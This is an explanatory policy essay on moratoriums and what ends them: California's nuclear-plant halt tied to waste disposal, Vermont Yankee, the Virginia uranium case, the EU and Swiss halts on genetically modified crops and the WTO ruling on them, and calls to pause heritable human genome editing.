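Tarlock is right that the legislators cared about safety, but goes too far in denying any difference between the safety and economic purposes, because they call for different evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that storing one plant's spent fuel costs $10 million a year. Customers will have paid $200 million if a repository opens after 20 years, and $1 billion if it opens after 100. Laboratory proof that the storage casks won't leak for a century would reassure the neighbors, but it wouldn't help anyone predict how much customers will pay. A federal promise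 to pay all storage costs after year 20 would cap the customers' bill at $200 million without easing the neighbors' worries.

Neither piece of evidence would lift California's moratorium, since the statute requires the disposal method itself, but they would matter in court. Once the judges had accepted cost as the law's purpose, anyone challenging the law again would need to show that the costs had become predictable, and more data on radiation would be irrelevant.

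### Another word for safety

Vermont tried to use the same legal opening and failed. In 2006, days after Entergy applied for a federal license to run its Vermont Yankee reactor for another 20 years, the state senate took up a bill that became Act 160. The act let the plant operate after March 21, 2012, only if the legislature explicitly approved. An earlier law, Act 74, set a similar rule for storing the plant's waste. If legislators did nothing, the plant would have to close, and no court could review their inaction.

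A federal appeals court struck down both rules in 2013. The opinion, *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* (FindLaw), draws on many hours of recordings of committee meetings and floor debates. One committee chair, told that states can't regulate radiation safety, replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." A legislator working on Act 74 warned a colleague that their case could "only be about economics and aesthetics".

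The judges also compared Vermont's official reasons with what the laws would do. The state said it wanted more varied and cheaper sources of power. But the reactor supplied only a third of the state's electricity, and local utilities could already buy from other suppliers. Entergy sold its power on the open wholesale market, so its customers could switch if the cost of storing waste raised its prices. Californians in the 1970s had no such choice, because one utility generated their power and sold it to them.

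This suggests that a law's purpose can stop applying even though the law hasn't changed. If an independent company offered to build a reactor in California at its own risk and sell the power wholesale, the state would find it harder to argue that it was protecting captive customers. The Vermont ruling doesn't bind California courts, though, and opponents could still argue that taxpayers might end up paying for abandoned waste.

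The judges conceded that many Vermont legislators probably also had legitimate motives, and that the Supreme Court had never made clear how much improper motive invalidates a law. They didn't settle the question because the record contained so much talk about radiation that the legislation would fail any test. The question remains a problem for moratoriums passed for several reasons. If 40% of a moratorium's supporters in the legislature feared radiation and 60% feared high bills, judges would still have to uphold or strike down the law as a whole. One of the three judges, Susan Carney, concurred "reluctantly", doubting that Congress had intended the result (VermontBiz's *State loses appeal on right to close Vermont Yankee*).

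### What the 2019 uranium decision changed

In 2019 the Supreme Court returned to the question of motive. Virginia had halted uranium mining in 1983, and a company that wanted to mine the country's largest known deposit sued. It argued that the state's real concern was radiation from milling the ore and storing the leftover waste, which only the federal government may regulate.

In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company, but the justices split three ways. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, thought courts should generally look at what a state did, not why. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that motive didn't matter here, because the federal act doesn't regulate mining on private land, but they declined to rule out considering motive in other cases. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others dissented and would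 have voided the mining halt if its purpose was to control milling.

SCOTUSblog's *Virginia’s moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* summarizes Gorsuch's objections to searching for legislators' motives. He argued that it encourages legislators to resort to "secrecy and subterfuge", could void one state's law and spare another's with identical wording, and unrealistically attributes a single purpose to a body with many members. The Vermont recordings support the first objection about as well as any evidence could. They also support Roberts's worry that judges who read only the text invite evasion.

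Courts can probably still examine a state's motive for halting new reactors. Gorsuch distinguished the 1983 case because it concerned plant construction, which the federal government has always regulated closely, and Ginsburg thought that examining motive was proper in that setting. A state that wants to halt new reactors today would therefore still be wise to state economic reasons. Judges can test a halt only against the law the challenger invokes, not on whether it is a good idea. That law might be the Atomic Energy Act or, as with Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, the rules of world trade.

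### Waiting for Washington

When the Supreme Court ruled in 1983, Californians had some reason to expect a short wait. Congress had just passed a law that required the president to recommend a first disposal site by March 1987 and the government to begin accepting spent fuel by 1998. Congress later selected Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The project suffered from technical and legal problems, poor management, licensing delays and rising costs, and the Department of Energy withdrew its license application. The judges in the Vermont case quoted an earlier finding that there was "not even a prospective site".

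The condition remains unmet. Neither the state's energy commission nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever found that a disposal technology has been demonstrated or approved, according to *AB 2647* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis of a nuclear power bill.

The main weakness of a condition that only an outside party can meet is that everyone else can do little to end the moratorium. A company can design a reactor that is cheaper or less likely to melt down, but the design won't help end California's moratorium unless it comes with a federally approved way to dispose of the waste. State officials can't approve a disposal method themselves. They also can't enforce a deadline, because the federal government would face no legal penalty for missing it.

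There is a good argument for keeping the moratorium. Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* quotes Haakon Williams, who runs a group that campaigns against new reactors, as saying the moratorium has "always been contingent" on a safe disposal method. If the lack of one was a sufficient reason to stop new plants in 1976, it still is. The federal government's long failure to provide one is also evidence that the legislators were right not to rely on a promise. If California had built more reactors in the 1980s, relying on the 1998 deadline, the state would now be storing their waste too.

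But the moratorium also made it harder to learn whether keeping it was still worthwhile. In a 2021 report on reaching 100% clean electricity, state agencies left new nuclear plants out of their modeling because of the moratorium, according to Assemblymember Lisa Calderon. Legislators therefore had no official comparison of a grid with new reactors and one without them.

### Small reactors and a study

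Attempts to end the moratorium have mostly failed to address the waste condition. Two bills would have exempted small reactors, which produce less waste than large ones but also have nowhere to send it. One covered reactors of up to 300 megawatts, less than a third of the size of a Diablo Canyon unit, and died in February 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The other covered "microreactors" of 20 megawatts or less. It failed in committee on April 6, though the committee agreed to reconsider it (GovBuddy's *AB 1757* (2026)).

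In February 2026, Calderon, a Democrat, and a Republican colleague introduced a broader exemption that would have covered reactor designs the federal government had licensed since 2005. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) attributes the proposal to climate goals and AI's growing demand for electricity. Critics, including the Sierra Club's California branch and the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the bill would allow conventional reactors as well as advanced ones (Davis Vanguard, 2026).

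On April 16 the bill was changed to order a study. Opponents celebrated the original bill's defeat, but the study bill became law on September 30, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). The energy commission has until January 1, 2028, to assess what advanced reactors could contribute and whether new plants in California would be cost-effective. State agencies may evaluate nuclear power in their planning, but the moratorium stays in place. The April version also directed the commission to recommend changes to state law, including the moratorium, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026).

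Opponents of new reactors asked for a study that counts the cost of guarding waste for as long as it stays hazardous. They quoted the 1983 decision, in which the Supreme Court accepted that nobody can estimate nuclear costs until the federal government settles on a disposal method. If that is still true, the commission can't finish the job the legislature gave it. But it could estimate a range, as investors do with other uncertain costs, and legislators could then decide whether the worst case was tolerable.

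The result may matter less than either side expects. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California utility has "the slightest interest" in building more reactors at such a cost. Southern California Edison did support Calderon's bill, but a utility can want the option to build without intending to use it. The more immediate decision is how long to run Diablo Canyon, which is exempt from the moratorium and supplies almost 9% of the electricity generated in the state. According to Patteson's *Becerra avoids backing nuclear energy in bid to govern power-starved California* (2026), the legislature has already postponed its closure once, to 2029 for one unit and 2030 for the other, and the next governor will decide whether it runs longer.

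### States that stopped waiting

Other states have repealed or loosened similar laws. Wisconsin and West Virginia repealed laws that had required a working national facility for the waste and evidence that a new plant made economic sense. Kentucky now requires a developer to have a plan for storing the waste, rather than a means of disposing of it permanently. Illinois first allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts and later allowed larger ones. Montana's legislature abolished a requirement, passed by ballot initiative, that voters approve any new reactor.

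These states acted even though the federal government still has no approved means of disposing of nuclear waste. Their legislators wanted electricity without carbon emissions, replacements for aging coal plants, or enough power to attract new industry. The benefits of ending the halt had grown, while the harm that justified it was as large as before.

The waste conditions stayed in force however much a state came to need the power. Wisconsin and West Virginia also had an economic test, but a plant that passed it would still have had to wait for the waste facility. Repeal is a legitimate answer when circumstances change, and it at least required legislators to vote in public. Kentucky's version addresses waste more openly, because it specifies what a developer must do with the material in the meantime. People who had supported the old laws out of fear of radiation got nothing in return, except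 where legislators replaced the old requirement with a new one.

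## Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union (EU) stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998 without passing a law, and its lawyers later denied that there had been a moratorium. Unlike California's moratorium, the halt had no statute stating what would end it. The governments behind the halt wanted different things, and the rules that ended it satisfied only some of them.

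### A halt without a law

The EU approved its last modified food products in April 1998. In October it approved two carnation varieties, altered for color and longer vase life. By then it had allowed 18 genetically modified organisms (GMOs) onto the market, according to a timeline on Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site.

A company that wanted to sell a new genetically modified crop needed approval under a 1990 EU law, and national governments voted on disputed applications. Approval required 62 of the 87 weighted votes, so governments with 26 votes could block it. France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg together had 30. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve a crop itself if the governments reached no decision, but it left the applications pending.

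In June 1999, after more than 20 hours of talks, the EU's environment ministers rejected France and Greece's call for a formal moratorium (BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999)). The EU had no power to impose one, according to BioWorld. Germany's minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that there would be a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999)). France had hoped for a joint declaration that would protect governments from lawsuits, The Independent reported.

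The governments instead put two separate declarations in the minutes. Both are reproduced in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), from Europaudvalget, the Danish parliament's Europe committee. In one, France, Greece, Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would have new approvals suspended until the EU adopted rules for labeling modified products and tracing them through the supply chain. The EU could meet this process condition without learning anything new about safety.

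Germany, Austria, Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set an outcome condition. They intended to approve nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on the environment or human health. This put the burden of proof on the companies, but no number of trials can show that a crop has no adverse effect at all.

Twelve of the EU's 15 members therefore backed one declaration or the other. Germany's group had 39 votes, so either group could block approvals on its own. A labeling law would satisfy only France's group, and a flawless safety study would satisfy only Germany's. Together the declarations worked much like an all-conditions rule, although nobody had proposed one.

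The Commission opposed a general suspension. It preferred to tighten the rules on labeling and traceability, and the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, asked governments to explain their positions (CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999)).

### Who was worried about what

Health and the environment mattered most to Germany's group. The ministers met after several food scares, and the public was uneasy about anything new in its food. Both declarations asked for risk assessments that took account of European ecosystems, because a crop that is harmless on an American prairie might crossbreed with wild relatives elsewhere. The British government's account in Hansard (1999) also mentions a concern about antibiotic marker genes, which scientists insert to identify the cells they have modified. The ministers agreed to identify and phase out the harmful marker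 genes.

France's group cared more about consumer choice. Shoppers need labels to avoid modified food, and reliable labels require records of where each ingredient came from. This concern applies whether or not the food is safe, because someone who avoids it for religious or ethical reasons needs the label as much as someone who fears an allergy.

Other critics objected to who would control the seed and distrusted companies such as Monsanto, which sold the crops and held much of the information about their risks. Others worried about the effect on farms. The European Parliament had proposed that regulators consider social and economic effects and that the law make someone liable for damage, but the ministers accepted neither idea, according to the environmental news service edie. Britain asked the Commission to consider a liability regime, and Germany's group welcomed the Commission's plan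 to assess the question. Neither declaration mentioned patents, seed prices or the survival of small farms, so neither tied the end of the halt to resolving those objections.

### Labels end the halt

Trittin had promised that the halt would last until new rules were in place. In December 2000 the EU agreed on a new approval law, which limited each approval to ten years and set clear timetables for decisions, but the halt continued. Environment Commissioner Margot Wallström, who had expected it to end that year, now thought governments wouldn't take a position "before all these elements are on the table", meaning further proposals for legislation (GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*). Companies could reasonably complain that the conditions for ending the halt had changed, though only people who had relied on Trittin's looser promise had been misled, because France's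 group had asked for labeling and traceability from the beginning.

The EU adopted its regulation on genetically modified food and feed, along with rules on labeling and traceability, on September 22, 2003 (EU Monitor). Approvals resumed in 2004, and the EU had approved nine products by early 2006, according to Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* (2006). The governments still rarely reached the required majority, and the halt ended because the Commission used its power to approve crops without it. The labeling rules gave the Commission a good reason to do so.

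None of this required a new finding about health. The crops that the EU had approved before the halt mostly stayed on the market throughout it, which would have been hard to defend if ministers had believed the technology was making people ill. The condition set by Germany's group had not been met either, because proving the absence of any adverse effect was as impossible in 2004 as in 1999. The new rules gave shoppers a choice and made the procedure more predictable. People who feared for their own health gained only the option to buy something else, and people who feared for the environment gained less, because labeling a crop does not stop its pollen from spreading to neighboring fields.

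### The trade panel's finding of undue delay

In May 2003, before the new rules were complete, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They challenged the general halt, the delays to particular products, and bans that individual governments had placed on crops the EU had already approved. Three years later, a WTO panel ruled against the EU on all three.

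The EU's lawyers argued that no general moratorium existed. The WTO panel found that one had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up (WTO (2006)). But it treated the moratorium as a decision to delay, not as a health measure. The halt therefore didn't need a scientific basis, though the complainants had hoped to show that it lacked one.

The halt did have to comply with a procedural rule. The WTO's agreement on health measures, which covers food safety and the protection of animals and plants, requires governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007) explains that the panel cared more about the reason for a delay than about its length. Regulators may take as long as they reasonably need to check whether a product meets their requirements. The panel wasn't persuaded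 that the delay was undue for one modified potato, even though the application had been pending for more than seven years. It did find undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined.

The panel considered two possible excuses for the general halt. The obvious one was that the old law was inadequate and Europe was waiting for a better law. The panel answered that the labeling and traceability requirements weren't yet EU law, so regulators couldn't have needed the time to check whether products met them. If the EU thought the requirements essential, it could have attached similar conditions to each approval.

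This is a serious problem for any moratorium that lasts until the government imposing it passes a law. The government can't easily use the missing law to excuse the delay, because it is responsible for passing that law. The panel's answer works better for labels than for traceability, though. Regulators can order one company to label its corn, but they can hardly use one approval to make every mill, trader and bakery in Europe keep records.

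The other excuse was that the science was still developing. The panel allowed for caution but thought that unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline", because some question about a new technology always remains open. A government can reach a decision on incomplete evidence, and that decision may be a refusal. Telos stresses that the duty to finish the procedure did not require approving the crop.

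### National bans and Article 5.7

The panel judged the national bans more strictly because it treated them as health measures. Countries including France, Germany, Italy and Greece had imposed nine such bans. Article 5.1 of the agreement requires governments to base health measures on a risk assessment. EU scientists had already assessed these products favorably. The governments relied on other studies, but the panel didn't accept any of them as a risk assessment. The EU argued that a responsible government may follow a minority of scientists. The panel accepted this only if the minority view appears in a risk assessment, and found that the EU hadn't identified an assessment containing one.

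That left Article 5.7, which lets a government act provisionally before the science is settled. The government must meet four requirements:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on the pertinent information available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

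A government has to meet all of them. But the panel treated Article 5.7 as a right, not an exception, so a country that challenges a provisional measure has to show that the measure fails the test.

The dispute was over what "insufficient" means. The EU argued that whether evidence is sufficient depends on how much protection a country wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists put the chance that a crop will spread into the wild at between 0.1% and 2%. A government willing to accept a 3% chance has enough evidence to approve the crop, but one that will accept no more than 1% doesn't, because it can't yet tell whether the crop meets its standard.

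The panel rejected this reading and held that evidence is insufficient only if scientists can't use it to do a proper risk assessment. The range in the example comes from such an assessment, so neither government could use Article 5.7, however wide the range was. Oliva and Zarrilli worry that one country's assessment could therefore prevent every other country from taking provisional measures.

The EU had the better argument here. A competent risk assessment can still be too imprecise for the decision a government has to make, and the government is entitled to decide how much risk to accept. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, later moved partway toward the EU's position. In a 2008 dispute over beef hormones, it accepted that new evidence can make previously sufficient evidence insufficient, and that a country seeking more protection than an international standard provides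 may still use Article 5.7.

The duties to investigate and review are the most useful part of the test for anyone drafting a moratorium. They require the moratorium's defenders to look for evidence that might end it, whereas Germany's group promised no research in 1999. But the duties may be hard to enforce. Lang (2008) points out that it is unclear what happens if a government adopts a provisional measure properly and then never does the research.

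### What the panel left open

The WTO panel "did not examine whether biotech products in general are safe or not", according to the interim ruling quoted in AFP's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* (2006), although many people had expected it to rule on whether modified food was safe. It also didn't decide whether a modified crop is legally "like" an ordinary one, or whether the EU may require approval before sale. The complainants hadn't challenged that requirement.

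The EU also argued that the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law. In its report, *European Communities* (WTO, 2006), the panel noted that experts still disagreed about this and declined to take a position. It accepted that a government may restrict a product for reasons outside the health agreement. Other trade rules would then apply, and these don't require a scientific basis.

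The Commission didn't appeal. The ruling supported its efforts to make governments drop their bans, but it didn't change how governments voted. In December 2006 the Commission asked the member governments to make Austria lift its bans on two varieties of modified corn, and only four of the 25 (Britain, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Sweden) supported it. Most governments still didn't want the crops in their fields, although the general halt was over. By December 2010 the EU could tell the WTO that it had authorized 34 GMOs since the panel began work, while the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August of that year (WTO (2010)).

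### The 2015 directive

In 2015 the EU stopped trying to make those governments agree. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) lets each country keep a modified crop out of its fields even after the EU has found the crop safe. The EU assesses health and environmental risks once for all members, and each government then decides separately whether it has other reasons to refuse the crop.

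A government can use the directive at two stages. Before the EU approves a crop, the government can ask the company to leave the country's territory out of the application. The government doesn't have to give a reason, but the company has to agree. After approval, the government can restrict or ban the crop by itself, but it needs a justification that doesn't conflict with the EU's risk assessment. According to the European Parliament, the permitted grounds include environmental and agricultural policy, land use, town planning, social and economic effects, public policy, and coexistence (keeping modified and ordinary crops apart).

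More than half of the member states soon excluded all or part of their territory from cultivation. They no longer had to claim that EU scientists were wrong, and the EU could approve a crop without forcing it on Austrian farmers. States could now cite the effects on farms, which the ministers had kept out of the risk assessment in 1999, as a separate legal ground for a ban.

Vermont's legislators had looked for "another word for safety" because federal law barred them from regulating radiation. The EU directive lists grounds other than safety for a ban, so a government that privately distrusts the EU's scientists can cite land use instead. The directive can't prevent this, but it reduces the need for it, because many governments do have economic or cultural objections that they can now state openly. A company can still challenge a ban in court, and *Directive 2015/412*, a legal outline on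 a Hungarian government site, warns that governments have received no "blank cheque" and will have to justify their bans.

The directive covers only cultivation. A country that refuses to grow a modified crop must still let shops sell approved food made from it, so people who worry about eating it have to rely on the label. The directive gave people who object to companies' control of seed a way to keep certain crops out of their country's fields, but it didn't change the patents. The separation also works only for harms that stay mostly within one country. Austria can decide what kind of farming it wants without stopping Spain from growing modified corn, but it couldn't protect itself in the same way if the corn endangered people everywhere.

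### Switzerland's five extensions

Switzerland, which isn't in the EU, imposed its moratorium openly and gave it an expiry date. In 2005 voters approved a five-year halt on growing modified crops commercially. It doesn't apply to field trials or to the sale of modified food and animal feed, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. The halt was due to end in November 2010, but parliament has extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030.

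In 2009 the government asked for the first extension to gain time to "develop scientific principles" (Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*). A national research program was already studying the benefits and risks of modified plants. In 2012 it reported finding no harm to health or the environment, but only modest economic benefits for Swiss farmers from the crops then available.

Those findings answered the question that had justified the delay, yet Parliament extended the moratorium to 2017 and then to 2021. Supporters now argued that consumers didn't want the crops and farmers had little use for them. The research program's economic finding partly supports that argument. But if a crop brings farmers little benefit, few will plant it, so weak demand is a poor reason to forbid it. It becomes a better reason if even a few fields would damage a national reputation that other farmers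 profit from.

The fourth extension, to the end of 2025, passed the lower house by 144 votes to 27. Members rejected an exemption for gene-edited plants and required a report on coexistence and on liability for contamination (AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*). Before agreeing to the extension, both houses told the government to propose, by mid-2024, a risk-based way for Switzerland to authorize plants from new breeding methods (*Gene Technology Act*).

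The government missed that date, and its unfinished law became the reason for the fifth extension. A parliamentary committee proposed two more years, but the government asked for five to avoid a gap between the old rules and the new ones. The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42 (Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*). In the upper house, Peter Hegglin argued that "trust is a precious commodity" and that selling Swiss food as GMO-free was working (Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*).

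The Swiss moratorium's defenders won every renewal, although on Gersen's argument about defaults an expiry date should favor opponents. An expiry date makes a difference when support is close to half or when the two houses disagree, but it couldn't help the Swiss opponents, who had about a fifth of the vote. It did make legislators give reasons in public every few years, so anyone can see that the reasons moved from missing science to weak demand, and then to missing legislation. In the EU after 1999, by contrast, a government could keep the halt going just by withholding its vote.

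### Gene editing reopens the question

Since the halt ended, breeders have learned to make small, precise changes to a plant's own genes, or to add a gene from a close relative. The EU calls these methods new genomic techniques. In 2018 its highest court ruled that plants whose own genes were altered by the new methods fall under the full GMO law. Critics such as Verfassungsblog (2026) argue that the ruling regulated these plants more strictly than their risks justified, since breeders can alter plants with radiation without the same authorization.

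On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted a regulation that partly lifts the halt. It entered into force on July 16 and will apply from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These plants are exempt from most of the GMO law, unless breeders have made them tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment, approval, labels and traceability.

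The regulation sorts plants mainly by risk, which affects people who had other reasons for caution. Breeders must label bags of category 1 seed so that farmers know what they are planting, but food made from the crop won't need a GMO label. For these plants, the EU is therefore removing the food labelling that helped end the halt in 2004. Governments will keep the right to refuse cultivation of category 2 plants, but not category 1. A country that opposes modified crops to protect its small farms will lose the right to refuse category 1 plants because scientists consider them as safe as ordinary ones, even though its objection was never about safety.

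Organic farmers keep more protection, since neither category may be used in organic production. The regulation finally addresses control of seed, but offers little binding protection. Companies must declare their relevant patents when they apply for category 1 status. The regulation also provides for a voluntary code on fair licensing, an expert group and a study of how patents affect breeders. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Defenders can answer that the study may lead to legislation, but companies will be able to sell the plants either way.

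Switzerland is moving more slowly. The government has drafted a law on new breeding techniques, but the industry association Scienceindustries complains that the law's requirements would make the techniques much harder to use. In September 2024, opponents of looser rules launched a popular initiative to keep genetic engineering under strict control (AgbioInvestor's *Swiss GMO Moratorium to be Extended* (2024)). Voters began the moratorium in 2005, and they could also decide what replaces it if the initiative reaches the ballot.

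## Heritable genome editing and the demand for societal consensus

The gene-editing tools that plant breeders use also work on human embryos. Doctors already use such tools to alter some of a patient's cells, such as blood cells, but the patient's children don't inherit those changes. Heritable genome editing alters an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. It could keep parents from passing on a severe inherited disease, and it might one day let them choose other traits. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first edited children, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to resist HIV. By then scientists had spent three years debating what would have to happen before anyone did this.

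### Two conditions

In 2015 researchers in China reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit in Washington. Its twelve organizers set out their position in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). Before any clinical use, they wanted "broad societal consensus" and a resolution of the safety and efficacy issues, which meant weighing the risks against the benefits and the alternatives. They thought no proposed use met these criteria, and they wanted the question revisited regularly.

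The organizers let laboratory work on edited embryos continue as long as nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy, so researchers could gather evidence on safety during the halt. The organizers also asked for consensus on a particular application rather than on the technology as a whole. A society might therefore lift the halt in part, accepting editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease but still refusing it for height.

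Besides medical accidents, they feared that permanent enhancements for some people would deepen inequality, and they doubted whether people should deliberately alter human evolution. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, a review of more than 200 publications, found that 42% discussed informed consent and 26% discussed human dignity. (CRISPR is the most widely used editing tool.) Nobody can ask a future child for consent, however accurate the editing becomes. Better laboratory results therefore can't resolve these concerns, which only the consensus condition covers.

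### Evidence of safety

An editing tool can change the wrong stretch of DNA (an off-target change) or alter only some of an embryo's cells (mosaicism). Even a perfect edit might cause harm decades later, or in a descendant whose other genes are different. Researchers can look for the first two problems in a laboratory, but they would detect the delayed harms only by following people or animals for years.

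Smith (2024), in *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, argues that regulators should compare editing errors with the mutations that occur naturally. Everyone is born with about 70 mutations that neither parent had, and most of them do no detectable harm. This benchmark is sensible, because a rule against any new mutations would forbid ordinary conception. But the number of mutations doesn't measure their harm, and one error in a tumor suppressor gene could do more damage than 70 elsewhere.

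Smith would also have clinics remove 5 to 10 cells from each edited embryo and read their DNA before starting a pregnancy. Because of mosaicism, this test can miss errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of an embryo's cells carry a harmful error and that these cells are evenly spread. A sample of ten cells would miss the error about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a sample of five would miss it about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The sampled cells also come from the layer that forms the placenta, so a clean result is weaker evidence about the child.

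An international commission proposed a staged pathway in 2020, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Scientists would first have to show that they could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without causing unwanted ones. The commission thought they could not yet do this. Once they could, each country would decide whether to permit any use. The earliest uses would be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy child genetically related to both of them. Doctors would follow the children, and if possible their descendants, before anyone considered wider uses.

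The pathway is much easier to apply than the 2015 wording, because a regulator can check whether a developer has completed each stage. Scully (2020) points out in *Heritable human genome editing* that the commission focused on scientific and technical matters and was careful to say so. It asked for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decided, but didn't say what the dialogue had to produce.

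### How criteria replaced consensus

The retreat from consensus had begun in February 2017, 14 months after the summit. A committee of the US academies concluded that clinical trials "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight, with criteria including the absence of reasonable alternatives. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, called this an about-face. Baylis, who had helped write the 2015 statement, objected that the committee had changed the question for the public. In 2015 people were to discuss whether anyone should edit embryos at all, but the 2017 committee had already decided this for serious disease and left the public to discuss enhancement.

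The 2017 committee still wanted wide public participation. So did the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, which found in 2018 that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances (*Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*). But a requirement for participation, unlike one for consensus, doesn't depend on the public agreeing. A government can meet it by holding a consultation and then go ahead even if most people say no.

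Baylis suspects that the 2017 report assumed scientists would eventually satisfy the safety condition but that societal consensus was unattainable. If so, the report dropped the consensus requirement because it was hard to meet, and the objections behind it remained.

The Nuffield Council made one of those objections a separate condition. It would permit editing only where nobody could reasonably expect it to create or worsen social division. Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses*, warn against reading such rules too strictly, because even if a government offered editing for free, some parents would decline, and their children would be worse off than children whose parents accepted. They suggest that the people who gain should compensate those who lose. A compensation requirement would at least give officials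 something to check, though it is hard to say what a child who missed a cure is owed.

### The 2018 births and the call for a moratorium

He Jiankui had met neither condition. His stated reason was that the twins' father carried HIV. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, experts on the virus replied that doctors could already prevent father-to-child transmission without gene editing. A Chinese court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally, and he went to prison for three years. Several scientists abroad had known about the experiment but had not raised it publicly.

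People reacted to the births in opposite ways. The organizers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong that same week, called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward clinical use, which campaigners saw as a sign of momentum toward going ahead. Many critics accused He of defying an international consensus, and Baylis asked in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* which consensus they meant. People widely agreed that He had acted too early, but not on what conditions should have been met first.

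In March 2019 a group that included Baylis, the geneticist Eric Lander and the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. Countries would voluntarily pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, such as five years. *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* summarizes the conditions for allowing a particular use after that. A country would have to give public notice, discuss the plan internationally, evaluate it openly and establish broad societal consensus at home. Lander said the group wanted "to make sure that countries don't do things secretly", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*.

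Only the proposal's absolute halt had an expiry date. The conditions would have applied indefinitely, so a country that did nothing would have kept its restriction. The group also narrowed the required consensus from society in general to a single nation. This made the condition easier to meet and prevented one country from blocking another, but it fits less well with the 2015 organizers' warning that edited genes would not stay within any one country.

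The US National Institutes of Health supported the call, as The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* reports. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* accepted a moratorium as the minimum but expressed disappointment that the group hadn't asked for a binding international prohibition. In a separate letter, 62 experts asked the US health secretary for a binding moratorium.

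Governments never turned the 2019 call for a moratorium into an agreement. Smith nevertheless writes that the births led to a five-year international moratorium, and treats it as about to expire. National laws, which differ between countries, are what restrict heritable editing. Xafis and colleagues cite a survey of 106 countries in which none explicitly permitted it, though some had exceptions or unclear rules. A patient or clinic could therefore look for the country with the weakest law.

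A third summit met in London in 2023, and its organizers concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. They wanted it to be at least reasonably safe and effective, legally approved, and developed under rigorous oversight. They considered public debate important, but they replaced the 2015 requirement of consensus with legal approval, which a parliament can give by a majority of one vote.

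### What would show that consensus exists

Baylis has done more than anyone to describe what consensus would look like, but admits having no complete answer. One model is the Navajo practice of discussing an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their view worth pressing. Quakers look for a shared sense of direction without requiring every member to agree. A women's peace camp asked whether anyone felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing. In a later book, Baylis settled on a similar test, in which dissenters must feel heard and be able to stop opposing the decision without feeling morally compromised.

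These methods come from communities whose members can meet and know one another. In a country of millions, it would be hard to tell whether opponents had accepted a decision or had run out of money and energy to fight it.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Editing the Human Genome* (2020) objects that Baylis's test creates a "naysayer's veto", and suggests a supermajority as a more plausible reading. The two readings can give different answers. Suppose 75% of a country favors editing to prevent a fatal disease, 20% oppose it but would accept the decision, and 5% believe that accepting it would betray their principles. A two-thirds rule would allow the editing. Under Baylis's test the 5% might block it, unless "broad" allows for a few holdouts, and nobody has said how many. The foundation also asks why this technology should need a supermajority when research on embryonic stem cells or AI does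 not, although the 2025 superintelligence statement makes a similar demand for AI.

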